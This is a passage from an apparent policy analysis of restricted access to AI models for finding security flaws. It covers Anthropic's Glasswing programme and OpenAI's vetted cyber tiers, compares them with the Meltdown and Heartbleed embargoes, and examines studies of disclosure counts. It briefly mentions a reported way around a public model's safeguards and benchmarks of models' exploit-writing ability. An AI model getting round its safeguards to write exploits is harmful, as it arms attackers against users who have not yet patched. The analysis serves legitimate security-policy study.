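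The same dashboard shows that the outside firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws, but only 1,862 reports had reached maintainers by that route. Some of the other 4,147 were duplicates of known bugs, and Anthropic attributes the backlog to a shortage of people to process it. There is no sign that it held anything back to favour a partner. Even so, a maintainer whose flaw is in the queue is in the position FreeBSD was in for most of 2017, unaware of a problem that others already know about.

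The security writer Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, published on Schneier on Security, that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws and that Anthropic refused to release details, in effect saying "trust us". Anthropic answered that details would endanger users until patches were widely installed. It also publishes a ledger of hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a text that lets anyone check the text later without revealing it now. When Anthropic publishes a flaw, outsiders can confirm that the details match the earlier entry and work out how long Anthropic waited, but the ledger doesn't record who else knew in the meantime.

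Distributions get little from this arrangement. The policy has no general step for warning them before a fix is public. After the fix is public, Anthropic usually waits 30 days before publishing full technical details, so that downstream users have time to install it. Theori waited 28 days with Copy Fail, and the distributions were still unprepared because nobody had told them which fix was urgent. The 30-day wait would help Debian more if Anthropic also told Debian's security team which fixes were urgent. The policy comes close to this for flaws that affect many projects at once, where Anthropic aims to notify the affected parties and give every maintainer what they need before publication.

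### The Meltdown insiders and the Glasswing partners

Four of the seven companies that answered Congress's questions about the Meltdown embargo, Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, were Glasswing launch partners. The other three, Intel, AMD and Arm, weren't listed, although any of them could have been among the unnamed organisations. Cloudflare, one of the first companies to hear about Heartbleed, was using Mythos Preview by May.

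The biggest difference from 2017 is that the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports Linux and many other open-source projects, was included from the first day, alongside Microsoft. The Linux kernel's x86 maintainers heard about Spectre months after Microsoft did, and Debian heard when the public did. Zemlin (2026), the foundation's chief executive, wrote in *Introducing Project Glasswing* that access must not be "concentrated in the hands of the few with the cash and the headcount", and that maintainers would get the tools for free. However, the foundation's inclusion didn't automatically give its developers access to the model, and individual maintainers had to apply through a separate Anthropic programme for open source.

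Most of the named partners easily pass the test for favouritism, because so many people use their operating systems, browsers, network equipment and cloud services that any list based on harm would include them. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell access to Anthropic's models through their clouds, but they would have qualified without that tie.

JPMorganChase's place on the list is harder to explain. A large bank mostly runs software that other people write. An attack on it could do enormous damage, but so could an attack on one of the largest European banks, and none of those was on the list. If Anthropic would have turned down a European bank with as many customers, JPMorganChase's place was favouritism. Anthropic hasn't explained the choice, and without the names of the other 40 organisations, outsiders can't tell whether a European bank was among them.

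Mosk points out that all the launch partners had their headquarters in the United States. Chinese and Russian companies couldn't join because of restrictions Anthropic had already adopted before Glasswing. Independent researchers who search companies' software for flaws had no access either. Their ability was a good reason to include them, but trusting them was harder because Anthropic would have had to check thousands of individuals.

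Willison, who wasn't a partner, accepted the restriction at launch, writing "I can live with that." The risks seemed credible to him, and he thought giving trusted teams extra time was a reasonable trade-off.

### Europe's wait

The Next Web reported that euro-area finance ministers, the European Central Bank and several governments demanded access after learning that Mythos had found flaws in systems that European banks and governments use every day. No European institution could see the findings. According to IAPP, Anthropic declined to meet members of the European Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. Meanwhile, OpenAI was offering the EU access to its own new model.

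Anthropic proposed giving ENISA access in late May. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) repeated a Financial Times report that ENISA and NATO had received it. The report was premature for ENISA, whose spokesperson said the conditions were still being negotiated, including how much access Anthropic itself would have to EU systems (heise online, *Anthropic opens Mythos*).

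The US government then added to the delay. In June Anthropic released its next model as Mythos 5 for approved users and as the more restricted Fable 5 for the public. According to CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), the government ordered both offline worldwide three days after Fable 5 came out, citing a claimed way around the safeguards. It lifted the order on 30 June, but Mythos 5 was still available only to approved US organisations, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. ENISA began testing Mythos 5 around September, but by then Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, that the agency couldn't use.

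ENISA had a fairly weak claim to the model in April, since it doesn't write the software that banks run. It had a better claim to the findings because, like US-CERT in 2018, it advises many organisations that need to know what to patch. Anthropic or its partners could have briefed it on urgent flaws without giving it the model. The US government's position has changed more than Europe's. Intel didn't warn the US government about Meltdown in 2017, but in 2026 the government could stop a foreign agency from using the model.

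### OpenAI's route to entry

A week after Glasswing began, OpenAI took a different approach. Its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced that the Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which had started in February, would expand to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Applicants prove who they are, and OpenAI's models then refuse fewer of their security requests. In OpenAI's example, a defender asks for code that demonstrates a published flaw, to check whether a patch works. The ordinary version of GPT-5.5 refuses and suggests applying to the programme.

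OpenAI said it wasn't "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described OpenAI's approach as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses them. An identity check is less open to favouritism than an invitation, because people with no connection to the company can pass it. But it protects less well against misuse, because it doesn't establish what a person intends to do.

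OpenAI still chose who could use its strongest tools. GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its model with fewer restrictions, went first to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. In August the company split its wider security programme, Daybreak, into Blue and Red tiers and introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber for approved users, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*. OpenAI's page for its newest model, *GPT‑6 Cyber*, is dated 5 November and sends applicants to an enterprise form. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, reported that only a small number of approved customers would get it at first, because of fears about how attackers could use it.

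O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, named Mozilla, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks as early users, the last two of which were also Glasswing launch partners. O'Shei thought the restriction was practical, but objected that companies able to afford compliance contracts would get protection while independent maintainers would be "on the receiving end of automated discovery tools". OpenAI's *Daybreak* advertises $1 billion in credits for defenders, which would help with cost but wouldn't give volunteers more time to read reports.

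Anthropic had meanwhile moved towards open applications. On 6 October it replaced Glasswing's single list with three tiers, set out in its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). All three give access to Anthropic's newest restricted model, which by December was Mythos 5.2.

| Tier | Permitted work includes | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Checking flaws, analysing malware, responding to break-ins | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
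| Red Team Access | Writing exploits, authorised test attacks | Organisations, up to 75 users | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, up to 25 users | None; the US government takes part in the review |

An open-source maintainer with a paid account and a passport can therefore apply for a model that only invited organisations could use in April. The rules are public, and applicants Anthropic rejects can reapply after seven days. These are big improvements on Intel's private list. But an independent researcher, however skilled, can't apply for the tier that allows writing exploits.

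Glasswing's members kept one advantage. Anthropic said it would move them into Specialized Access, the top tier, while newcomers must show that they are authorised to test critical systems and that Red Team Access doesn't cover their work. It tells new applicants that running critical infrastructure isn't enough to qualify. A company that joined in June because many people use its software could therefore have wider access than an identical company applying in October. Unless Anthropic asks existing members for the same evidence, this favours the companies it chose first.

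### How long the head start lasts

The Meltdown embargo ended for everybody on the same day, but a head start with an AI model ends at different times for different people, and a new model can create another. The table measures time from the launch on 7 April.

| Who | What they could use | When | Time after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch partners | Mythos Preview | March | Already using it |
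| About 150 more organisations | Mythos Preview | From 2 June | 8 weeks or more |
| The public | Fable 5, with safeguards | June for three days, then again after 30 June | 2 to 3 months |
| ENISA | Mythos 5 | Around September | About 5 months |
| Verified individuals | Mythos 5.1, with fewer blocks | From 6 October | 6 months |

Some maintainers may have had the model earlier through the open-source programme. For a researcher without such access, the six-month wait is close to the 216 days that the chip makers had with Meltdown.

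How much those without access missed depends on the task. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 tests, mostly of writing exploits, and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. According to Mosk, Mythos Preview scored 57.2 on one of these tests, ExploitBench, compared with 40.7 for GPT-5.5 and 38.1 for Anthropic's best public model at the time.

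Mythos Preview's lead in finding flaws was less clear. Earlier models were already good at finding them, and some of the surge in discoveries may have come from the extra spending. In curl, a heavily checked tool for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl's maintainer saw no sign that the model was better than earlier AI tools.

This makes the restriction easier to defend. Attackers need a working exploit, while defenders can often fix a flaw without one. Keeping Mythos Preview private therefore withheld more from attackers than from the excluded defenders, who could find many of the same flaws with public models if they had the money. Those defenders did lose access to exploits that could confirm a suspected flaw was real and save them from checking false alarms.

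Public models caught up on some tests within about four months. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Mythos Preview was the first to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. According to CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, four publicly released models with private weights had also finished it by August, and the best succeeded in 7 of 10 attempts. However, the testers switched off the safeguards on US models, which ordinary customers can't do.

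Open-weight models matter more for the length of the head start, because anyone can download one and remove its safeguards. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two recent open-weight models matched closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, down from a gap of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. The institute describes this gap as preparation time for defenders. If counted from April, that time would have run out between August and November 2026, though the institute cautions that open models may not make a jump as large as Mythos Preview's so quickly.

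Tests of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, suggest that the gap was closing unevenly. In July it finished the simulated attack once in ten attempts, and its safeguards didn't stop it from trying. But it never reached the most serious kind of exploit in 41 ExploitBench tasks, while the best models did so in 20 on average. TechInformed reported that Moonshot has since released the weights. Later open models may have come closer. In June, Anthropic forecast that many other companies would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027.

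OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls this period a "defender's window". It is short compared with the time repairs take. Suppose a partner found a flaw on 7 April and released a patch two weeks later. Companies can take over half a year to install a patch widely, so many machines could still have been exposed in late October, near the end of the institute's range. If a flaw was still in Anthropic's queue in November, the window had ended before its maintainer heard about it.

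## What changed for software inside and outside Glasswing

Glasswing's members published many more flaws in their own products after they got Claude Mythos Preview, but so did some companies outside the programme. Mosk, of Queen Mary University of London, tried to separate the effect of access from everything else that changed in 2026. His study counts the CVEs published for each company's products every month from October 2025 to September 2026, six months on either side of the launch. Companies usually publish a CVE with a fix, so a rising count mostly means a company is removing more flaws, not that its software is getting worse.

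The group with access consists of the 12 launch partners and IBM, which announced its membership in May. The main comparison group is 267 Chinese companies, from Huawei and Lenovo to small router makers. Since September 2025 Anthropic has barred Chinese-owned companies from all its models, so none of them could join Glasswing.

### Comparing two changes

A simple before-and-after count would mix Glasswing's effect with changes that affected everyone, such as better public AI tools. Mosk therefore used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in one group with the change in another. Suppose members' monthly count of flaws rose from 30 to 66, a factor of 2.2, while Chinese companies' rose from 10 to 11, a factor of 1.1. The estimated effect of access would then be 2.2 divided by 1.1, or a factor of 2.

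Before the launch, Microsoft averaged about 100 CVEs a month and CrowdStrike almost none. To compare companies of such different sizes, the study uses logarithms, which turn equal proportional changes into equal differences:

$$\log(1+N_{it}) = \alpha_i + \delta_t + \beta\,G_{it} + \varepsilon_{it}$$

Here $N_{it}$ is the number of flaws published for company $i$ in month $t$. The term $\alpha_i$ is the company's usual level, $\delta_t$ is whatever affected all companies that month, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ is the unexplained remainder. $G_{it}$ is 1 once the company has access and 0 before, so $\beta$ measures the effect of access. Adding 1 to each count avoids taking the logarithm of zero.

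The method assumes that without Glasswing both groups' disclosures would have grown by the same proportion. Nobody can test this directly, but the two groups did not diverge significantly in the months before members got the model. When Mosk pretended that Glasswing had started a year earlier, he found no effect.

### The main result

The estimate of $\beta$ is 0.784 log points. Since $e^{0.784} \approx 2.19$, members' disclosures grew by about 119% relative to those of the Chinese companies. Before the launch, each member disclosed an average of 29.2 flaws a month. Adding the 1 from the formula gives 30.2, and 119% of that is about 36 extra disclosures per company per month, or roughly 470 for all 13.

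The actual increase was larger than the model's estimate. Members published an average of 116 flaws a month, up from 29, or about 1,100 more a month across the group. The model gives each company's proportional change equal weight, but most of the extra flaws came from Microsoft and Google, which each published around 600 or more a month from June.

Members' high-impact flaws rose to about two and a half times their earlier level, relative to the Chinese companies, so the increase wasn't mostly in minor flaws. Flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as a missing permission check, rose about as much as those that a crash can confirm. The median time between reserving a CVE number and publishing it fell from 75 days to 22, so members weren't just clearing out old reports.

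Several things suggest that 120% overstates the effect of Mythos Preview. The average Chinese company published less than one flaw a month, and a company that published none before or after the launch counts as having had no growth. When Mosk kept only the 27 Chinese technology companies he had identified by name, the members' relative increase fell to about 90%. VulDB, which issues many of the CVEs for Chinese products, also issued far fewer from May to July, which would have made the members' lead look bigger in those months.

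The ban on Chinese companies also covered Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released to the public in February. Allowing for a separate effect starting that month lowers the estimate for Mythos Preview to 0.486, or about 63%. This may be too low, because the launch partners were already using Mythos Preview in March and the adjustment attributes March's rise to Opus 4.6.

The number of flaws found by members' own teams rose from about 4 a month per company to 32, which is the best evidence that the model helped. But reports from outside each company rose from 18 to 54, a larger increase in absolute terms. Some of those came from other members, but many came from people who had no access to Mythos Preview.

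### Similar companies left outside

Comparing Glasswing members with companies that Anthropic could have chosen as launch partners is a better test of favouritism than comparing them with Chinese companies, because Anthropic had excluded Chinese companies before Glasswing existed. Mosk uses 26 large companies that could have been chosen, including Oracle, Adobe, SAP, five large banks, and the chip makers Intel and AMD, which knew about Meltdown before it was made public.

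Compared with this group, members' disclosures rose by 0.339 log points, or about 40%. By the same conversion as before, that is about 12 extra flaws per company per month. The table gives the main estimates, with ranges calculated from the study's standard errors.

| Comparison | Period | Log points | Members' relative change | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 267 Chinese companies | October 2025 to September 2026 | 0.784 | +119% | +46% to +229% |
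| The same, allowing for Opus 4.6 | October 2025 to September 2026 | 0.486 | +63% | +3% to +158% |
| 26 large non-Chinese companies | October 2025 to May 2026 | 0.339 | +40% | −5% to +107% |
| Chinese companies, pretend launch in April 2025 | October 2024 to September 2025 | −0.034 | −3% | −21% to +18% |

The 40% estimate is compatible with anything from no benefit to a doubling. A second test, designed for studies with few treated companies, gives a p-value of 0.031, so there probably was some benefit. The comparison covers only the first two months after the launch, because Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations on 2 June. The security company Rapid7, one of the 26, was among them, as *Rapid7 Gains Access To Anthropic’s Project Glasswing* (Woolwine, 2026) announced that month.

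The short period accounts for part of the gap between 40% and 120%. Even against the Chinese companies, members' lead was smaller at first. Measured from February, it was about 27% in the first month of access and 68% in the second.

Some of the 26 may also have had the model before June, since Anthropic gave it to over 40 unnamed organisations in April. Mosk counts Cloudflare as an outsider, but Anthropic reported on 22 May that Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs in its own systems under Glasswing. In the same update, Anthropic said Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before, but not which model Oracle used. Oracle's CVEs rose from 28 a month to 67 in April and May, then to 719 from June. If Oracle did have early access, counting it as an outsider understates the benefit of that access.

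Misclassifying Cloudflare hardly affects the estimate, because Cloudflare published no CVEs in April or May. But the study can miss many flaws, because companies seldom publish CVEs for systems that only they run. Cloudflare's 2,000 bugs are therefore almost entirely missing from the data. JPMorganChase and the five banks outside the programme published no CVEs, so the study can't show what JPMorganChase gained from access or what the other banks lost without it.

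All 26 companies are large, so the comparison doesn't show what happened to small vendors either. A large company left out in April probably suffered a real but moderate loss, at least over the first two months. This indicates how much access was worth, but not why Anthropic chose one company over another.

### Where the outside researchers went

Many independent researchers earn bug bounties, which are rewards for finding flaws in companies' products. After April, those who searched members' code competed with the members' own teams, who had a better model. Mosk followed 7,237 people and teams who were credited with finding at least one flaw in 2024 and didn't work for a member.

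Researchers who had worked only on members' code reported 57% fewer flaws in that code, relative to researchers who had never worked on it. They reported about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese vendors. They were no more likely to stop reporting altogether, so Mosk concludes that they moved to code where they didn't have to compete with the model. If he is right, vendors outside Glasswing got some extra help as a result.

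The help was modest, though. On average, the 981 researchers who had mostly worked on members' code each reported about one fewer flaw in that code every two years and about one more in other vendors' code every three years. Glasswing may not have caused all of this change, because their reports on members' code had been drifting down during 2025 and the move to other code sped up only after June.

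Reports to members from outside tripled, mostly because of researchers who hadn't been credited with any flaw in 2024, so the 57% figure also doesn't mean that outside reporting fell. Some members therefore had help from new outside researchers as well as their own access to the model.

### Distributions and the question of Red Hat

More disclosures mean more work for everyone who has to distribute the fixes. Mosk studied nearly 15,000 flaws that Debian, Ubuntu, Red Hat or SUSE tracked between October 2025 and July 2026. For flaws in members' products, the median time to a fix stayed at one day. The share fixed within 90 days may have fallen slightly, but the data rule out a drop of more than about 11 percentage points.

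The 30-day figure is less reassuring. The best estimate is a drop of only 3 points, but the range extends to about 21. Reports of attacks using Copy Fail appeared within a day of its publication, so a slowdown in the first month could do a lot of harm without affecting the 90-day figure. The study also records only when distributions released the fixes, not when users installed them.

Mosk writes that the distributions' security teams had no access to Mythos Preview. This is unconfirmed for Red Hat and may be wrong, because its owner, IBM, is a member of Glasswing. Announcing its membership on 19 May, IBM (2026) said it "has been identifying and remediating vulnerabilities in widely used software" as part of Glasswing. IBM also promoted Red Hat's work on open-source fixes in the announcement, but not as part of the programme. Red Hat refused to say in a customer FAQ, *Navigating Mythos and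 Project Glasswing Findings*, whether it took part or used the model.

Red Hat's access, if it had any, would affect only part of the period. But the study pools all four distributions, so quick work at Red Hat could hide a delay at Debian, which has no parent company to get it into Glasswing. Separate results for each distribution would show whether those certainly outside Glasswing kept up.

On 28 May, IBM and Red Hat announced Project Lightwell, a $5 billion effort to test fixes for open-source software and sell them by subscription. They said it "incorporates learnings" from Glasswing and OpenAI's programme. Its early users were 11 financial companies, including JPMorganChase and all five banks in Mosk's outside group. Red Hat promised to share fixes with the open-source projects but didn't say whether subscribers would get them first. If they do, paying customers will be able to patch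 before everyone else who runs the same code.

### Fewer attacks per flaw, but no fewer attacks

Attackers read CVEs too, so the extra disclosures could have given them more targets. Mosk checked two public catalogues of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of members' flaws no later than a month after publication. That share then fell by about two thirds relative to the Chinese companies. Compared with the 26 large companies, the one-month change wasn't significant, but the share exploited within three months fell by about two thirds from 1.9%.

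The number of exploited flaws didn't change detectably, staying at about 6.5 a month for all members together. The exploited share can still fall if members publish more flaws that no attacker uses. Before the launch, members published about 380 flaws a month, so 6.5 exploited flaws were 1.7% of the total. If they publish another 470 unexploited flaws a month, the total rises to 850 and the same 6.5 make up less than 0.8% of it.

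Dilution has an even stronger effect on the share of zero-days, which are flaws that attackers exploit before publication. Companies often learn of a zero-day by detecting an attack. A model can find flaws by reading code, without an attack to reveal them, so adding many such flaws lowers the zero-day share almost automatically.

Mosk concludes in his abstract that AI helped defenders find and fix more flaws before attackers exploited them. This is true in the narrow sense that there is no sign of attackers using the additional flaws, but nobody knows whether attackers would ever have found them. A fall in the number of zero-days would be better evidence of prevention, and Mosk acknowledges that he found no such fall. One would be hard to detect so far, because members have only about four zero-days a month and attackers had probably developed most of the 2026 ones before the launch.

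The counts are too small to rule out much. For flaws exploited within three months, they are compatible with a fall of about two thirds or a rise of over a third. Harm to the barred Chinese companies would be even harder to detect, because the first evidence of attacks on their products typically appears 175 days after publication, and the study's data end on 28 October, less than seven months after the launch.

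People who patch slowly clearly faced more risk, because the number of members' flaws with public exploit code rose by about two thirds, roughly in line with disclosures. Vincent Danen, Red Hat's head of product security, was also worried about speed. In an interview with Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Exposes the Enterprise Patch Gap as Exploitation Hits “Minus Seven Days”*, he repeated an estimate that attacks now begin on average seven days before publication, compared with four days after it in 2025. This doesn't contradict Mosk's results, since the average covers only exploited flaws.

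### Found but not published

The 470 extra disclosures a month are few compared with the 10,000 serious and mostly unpublished flaws that Anthropic and its partners had found by 22 May. Publishing 10,000 flaws would take about 21 months at that rate, and about nine at the actual increase of 1,100 a month. The comparison is rough, because about 50 partners contributed to the 10,000 and some of the flaws will never get a CVE. By October the total had reached at least 129,000 verified flaws, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026).

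Companies and distributions fixed published flaws as fast as before, but the repair times leave out the flaws in this backlog, which are still waiting for a fix. A member's customers can't tell whether the backlog includes a serious flaw in something they run.

Epoch AI's *Disclosure of serious cyber vulnerabilities spiked around the release of Claude Mythos* (2026) found a similar surge using a simpler method. Notable organisations published about 1,500 high- and critical-severity flaws in June, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Mythos Preview. The timing fits Glasswing, but the analysis has no comparison group and OpenAI was running a similar effort, so it cannot show how much of the surge came from access to Mythos Preview.

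For open-source projects, the main evidence comes from Anthropic's public ledger. VulnCheck, a security company that tracks exploited flaws, counted 37,966 findings there in November, of which only 217 were marked as fixed (*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*, 2026). Garrity (2026) had counted 15 fewer fixes in September. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, presented the 217 fixes as the result of the whole programme.

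That is a misreading, because *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) pointed out that the ledger covers only the open-source flaws that Anthropic handles itself, and leaves out whatever Microsoft or Cisco fix in their own products. The fixes should also be compared with the 5,087 flaws that Anthropic had reported to maintainers by then, rather than with all 37,966 findings. About 4% of the reported flaws were fixed, and Anthropic has said that it probably misses some fixes.

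Still, 4% is very low. Mozilla, which VulnCheck lists as a Glasswing participant, fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. That is more than the ledger records for 680 open-source projects. Checking reports also takes time, and curl's maintainers rejected 19 of the 34 published reports they received through Anthropic's scanner.

Having paid staff probably explains more of this difference than access to the best model. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a security tool for business customers in the spring, those customers used it with Claude Opus 4.7, a public model, to patch over 2,100 flaws. Anthropic attributed their speed to companies fixing their own code, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. A company outside Glasswing could therefore patch many flaws with a public model if it had engineers to spare, while a volunteer project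 could receive Mythos Preview's findings for free and still not have time to fix the flaws.

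## Ways to give early access without repeating the pattern

The table compares the main embargoes with Glasswing and OpenAI's programme. It includes Copy Fail, although the kernel team warned no distribution, because that policy also left some users worse off.

| Case | Who chose | Criterion | What outsiders lacked | For how long | What they had at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbleed, 2014 | Google, then people who already knew | Unpublished, apparently personal ties | Knowledge of the flaw | Up to 17 days | A fix, but no packages from several distributions |
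| Meltdown and Spectre, 2018 | Mostly Intel | Customers who could help | Knowledge of the flaws | Up to 216 days | Linux patches for Meltdown, nothing for the BSDs |
| L1TF, 2018 | Intel | Unpublished | Knowledge of the flaw | Months | OpenBSD had no fix for nine days |
| Copy Fail, 2026 | Nobody | None | Knowing which public fix was urgent | 28 days | The kernel's fix and a working exploit |
| Glasswing, 2026 | Anthropic | Harm an attack could do, by Anthropic's estimate | The model and its unpublished findings | 2 to 6 months for the model | Newer models, with more restrictions |
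| OpenAI's restricted models, 2026 | OpenAI | Identity and trustworthiness | Models that refuse fewer requests | No fixed end | The ordinary models |

An AI access tier starts the way an embargo does, with one company choosing, largely in private, which companies can repair their products before anyone else. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview. FreeBSD couldn't have lobbied Intel in 2017, because it didn't know there was anything to ask for.

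The differences between disclosing a flaw and giving access to a bug-finding model affect which remedies will work. A flaw affects a limited set of products, so an organiser can try to list everyone who needs to know, but such a model is useful to anyone who writes software. An organiser can't take back details of a flaw after sharing them, whereas an AI company can monitor how a customer uses a model and close the account. An embargo usually ends with a patch, but opening a model to everyone gives attackers a tool without giving their targets comparable protection.

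### Choosing by ability to fix

An organiser who wants to choose recipients by their ability to fix a flaw can start from the faulty component and list everyone whose own code has to change. This works only if somebody has kept track of who uses which components. FIRST's *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure* (2020) therefore advises vendors to keep an inventory of the components they use, and to make contact with suppliers, downstream vendors and peers before a flaw is found. It also acknowledges that vendors sometimes withhold information from their peers for competitive advantage.

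This rule would have changed the Meltdown disclosure the most. Intel would have told the BSD projects, the Linux kernel's x86 maintainers and Debian when the engineering began, whether or not they were customers. OpenSSL would also have heard about Heartbleed before CloudFlare did. The rule would not have helped DigitalOcean or Linode, which mostly install other people's fixes.

The main burden is record-keeping, and the records will have gaps. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products, will make manufacturers list the software components in each product. But as Ruohonen and Timmers point out, manufacturers needn't publish these lists, so a library's developers still won't be able to look up who depends on it.

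The rule needs adapting for AI models, because almost any software company can fix something. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) offers a more detailed scheme for "differential access", shaping who can use AI with strong hacking abilities so that defenders gain more than attackers. It scores organisations on maturity (how safely and effectively they could use the model) and criticality (how much depends on them). Operating system developers score high on both. A power company may be critical but have nobody who can use the model, so the paper suggests also giving access to the security firms that protect it.

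The criticality and trustworthiness scores both measure something relevant, but the suggested evidence could bring favouritism back. It includes an organisation's share of its market's revenue for criticality and peer references for trustworthiness. Revenue share would understate the importance of Debian, which has almost no revenue, and references would favour organisations with the kind of personal ties that seem to have decided who heard about Heartbleed early. An AI company could instead count the users who depend on an organisation, and accept an outside audit or a public record of fixing vulnerabilities quickly in place of references.

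### More people for less time

Manion told the Senate that cases involving more parties need shorter embargoes. An organiser can follow this advice without rushing the engineers by adding people in stages, telling those who must write fixes first and those who must test and install them near the end. The risk of a leak depends on the number of parties multiplied by the time they keep the secret. If all parties are equally likely to leak, adding 30 hosting companies for the last two weeks of a six-month embargo among ten parties raises that risk by only about a quarter.

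A short final stage would have helped Linode schedule its reboots, but it can't make up for telling a kernel developer late, as FreeBSD found when it got 11 days' notice.

The KRACK disclosure shows that a large group can keep a secret for weeks. According to Chen and van der Ham-de Vos, it began with at least 6 vendors and eventually covered 84, with CERT/CC's help. Some of the 84 may have joined after publication, but CERT/CC had notified a wide group seven weeks beforehand, and the embargo lasted until its planned date.

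Larger groups are harder to run. CERT/CC warns that separate conversations between participants don't scale well. Ten parties have 45 possible pairs, while 70 have 2,415. A shared mailing list avoids most of those conversations, but companies have to accept that competitors will read what they write.

### Handing the list to a coordinator

A neutral coordinator can decide whom to notify, so that the company responsible for the flaw doesn't choose among its own customers. CERT/CC did this for LeftoverLocals, a flaw in graphics processors. For Meltdown, a coordinator would probably have notified Debian and the BSD projects, since CERT/CC normally notifies more parties than Intel did.

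*A New Doctrine for Hardware Security* (Hastings, 2020) proposed a self-regulatory organisation, a body that an industry runs to police its own members, to mediate between researchers and chip makers. Researchers would then no longer have to wait on a chip maker's terms. One model is FINRA, which regulates US stock trading with authority from the Securities and Exchange Commission.

Another is JEDEC, which sets standards for memory chips. In 2014 researchers described Rowhammer, an attack that repeatedly reads one row of memory until bits in nearby rows change. Makers of memory chips and makers of memory controllers could each have left the repair to the other. JEDEC got them to share the work, although the first repair failed and nobody had tested the second when Hastings wrote.

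Memory makers follow JEDEC's standards because customers won't buy incompatible chips. A processor maker that ignored a disclosure body would face no such penalty, so the body would need another way to enforce its decisions. Hastings was mainly concerned with delay, and a body of chip makers might have shortened the Meltdown embargo. But it would have invited Debian only if its rules gave a place to people who neither make chips nor buy them in bulk. Hastings does credit the buyers in JEDEC with pushing it to take Rowhammer seriously, which is an argument for giving outsiders seats.

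Coordinators can also fail to pass warnings on. In *Your Vulnerability Disclosure Is Important To Us*, van Hove, van der Ham-de Vos and van Rijswijk-Deij (2023) studied what happened when they reported a real flaw to public bodies in the Netherlands and Belgium. The flaw let customers of some web hosting companies send email in another customer's name, and the forged messages passed the usual authenticity checks. About a third of the 342 Dutch municipalities were vulnerable.

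The researchers first contacted the security service that coordinates for all Dutch municipalities. It said it would contact those affected, but after three and a half months it hadn't emailed any of them. The national response team confirmed the flaw but didn't consider it a security problem and declined to follow up. When the researchers wrote directly to the organisations under these coordinators, some thanked them and fixed the flaw.

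This was one fairly modest flaw in one country, and a coordinator would probably have treated Meltdown more seriously. Direct contact also had problems. In a second round, with a related flaw, municipalities with a disclosure policy fixed just under 40% of the cases within 90 days, and those without one fixed fewer than 30%. But the coordinators withheld the warnings even though they had no commercial reason to. Neutrality removes a motive for favouritism but doesn't ensure that coordinators pass warnings on.

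van Hove and colleagues recommend that coordinators publish which kinds of report they will forward and which they won't. A time limit would also help. If the coordinator hadn't sent the warnings within a week, say, the finder could send them instead.

Manion didn't think a single global coordinator could handle every case. He suggested a more formal network of national coordinators, or independent charities or businesses. The Dutch national team already belonged to the informal network he described, so the same weakness could appear there. National coordinators aren't politically neutral either. CERT/CC is part of a research centre that the US Defense Department sponsors, and OpenBSD had objected to its involvement in KRACK largely for this reason.

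For AI models, the most likely outside gatekeeper is a government. In *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt call Glasswing and OpenAI's programme important but limited in scope, and want the US government to lead a larger effort. A government could include organisations that no AI company would think of, such as a town's water supplier. It could also keep companies out. Lawfare repeated a Wall Street Journal report that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give Mythos to another 70 companies.

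The June order that took Anthropic's models offline came after Amazon, one of Glasswing's launch partners, told the White House about a way around Fable's safeguards, according to the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*. The article argues that access restrictions need scrutiny if they can also give a government political leverage over companies.

### What EU law changes

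Since September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report actively exploited flaws in their products to a national response team and to ENISA. The Act covers most hardware and software that can connect to a network, but not cloud services. Ruohonen and Timmers give the deadlines as 24 hours for an early warning, 72 hours for an update and two weeks for a final report. The national team then alerts its counterparts in other EU countries where the product is available. Affected users must also be told.

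Even if the duty had existed then, it wouldn't have ended any of the embargoes in the table early. It applies only when there is reliable evidence of an attack, and the insiders had none for Heartbleed, Meltdown or Spectre before publication. A manufacturer can still keep an unexploited flaw private for six months and choose whom to tell.

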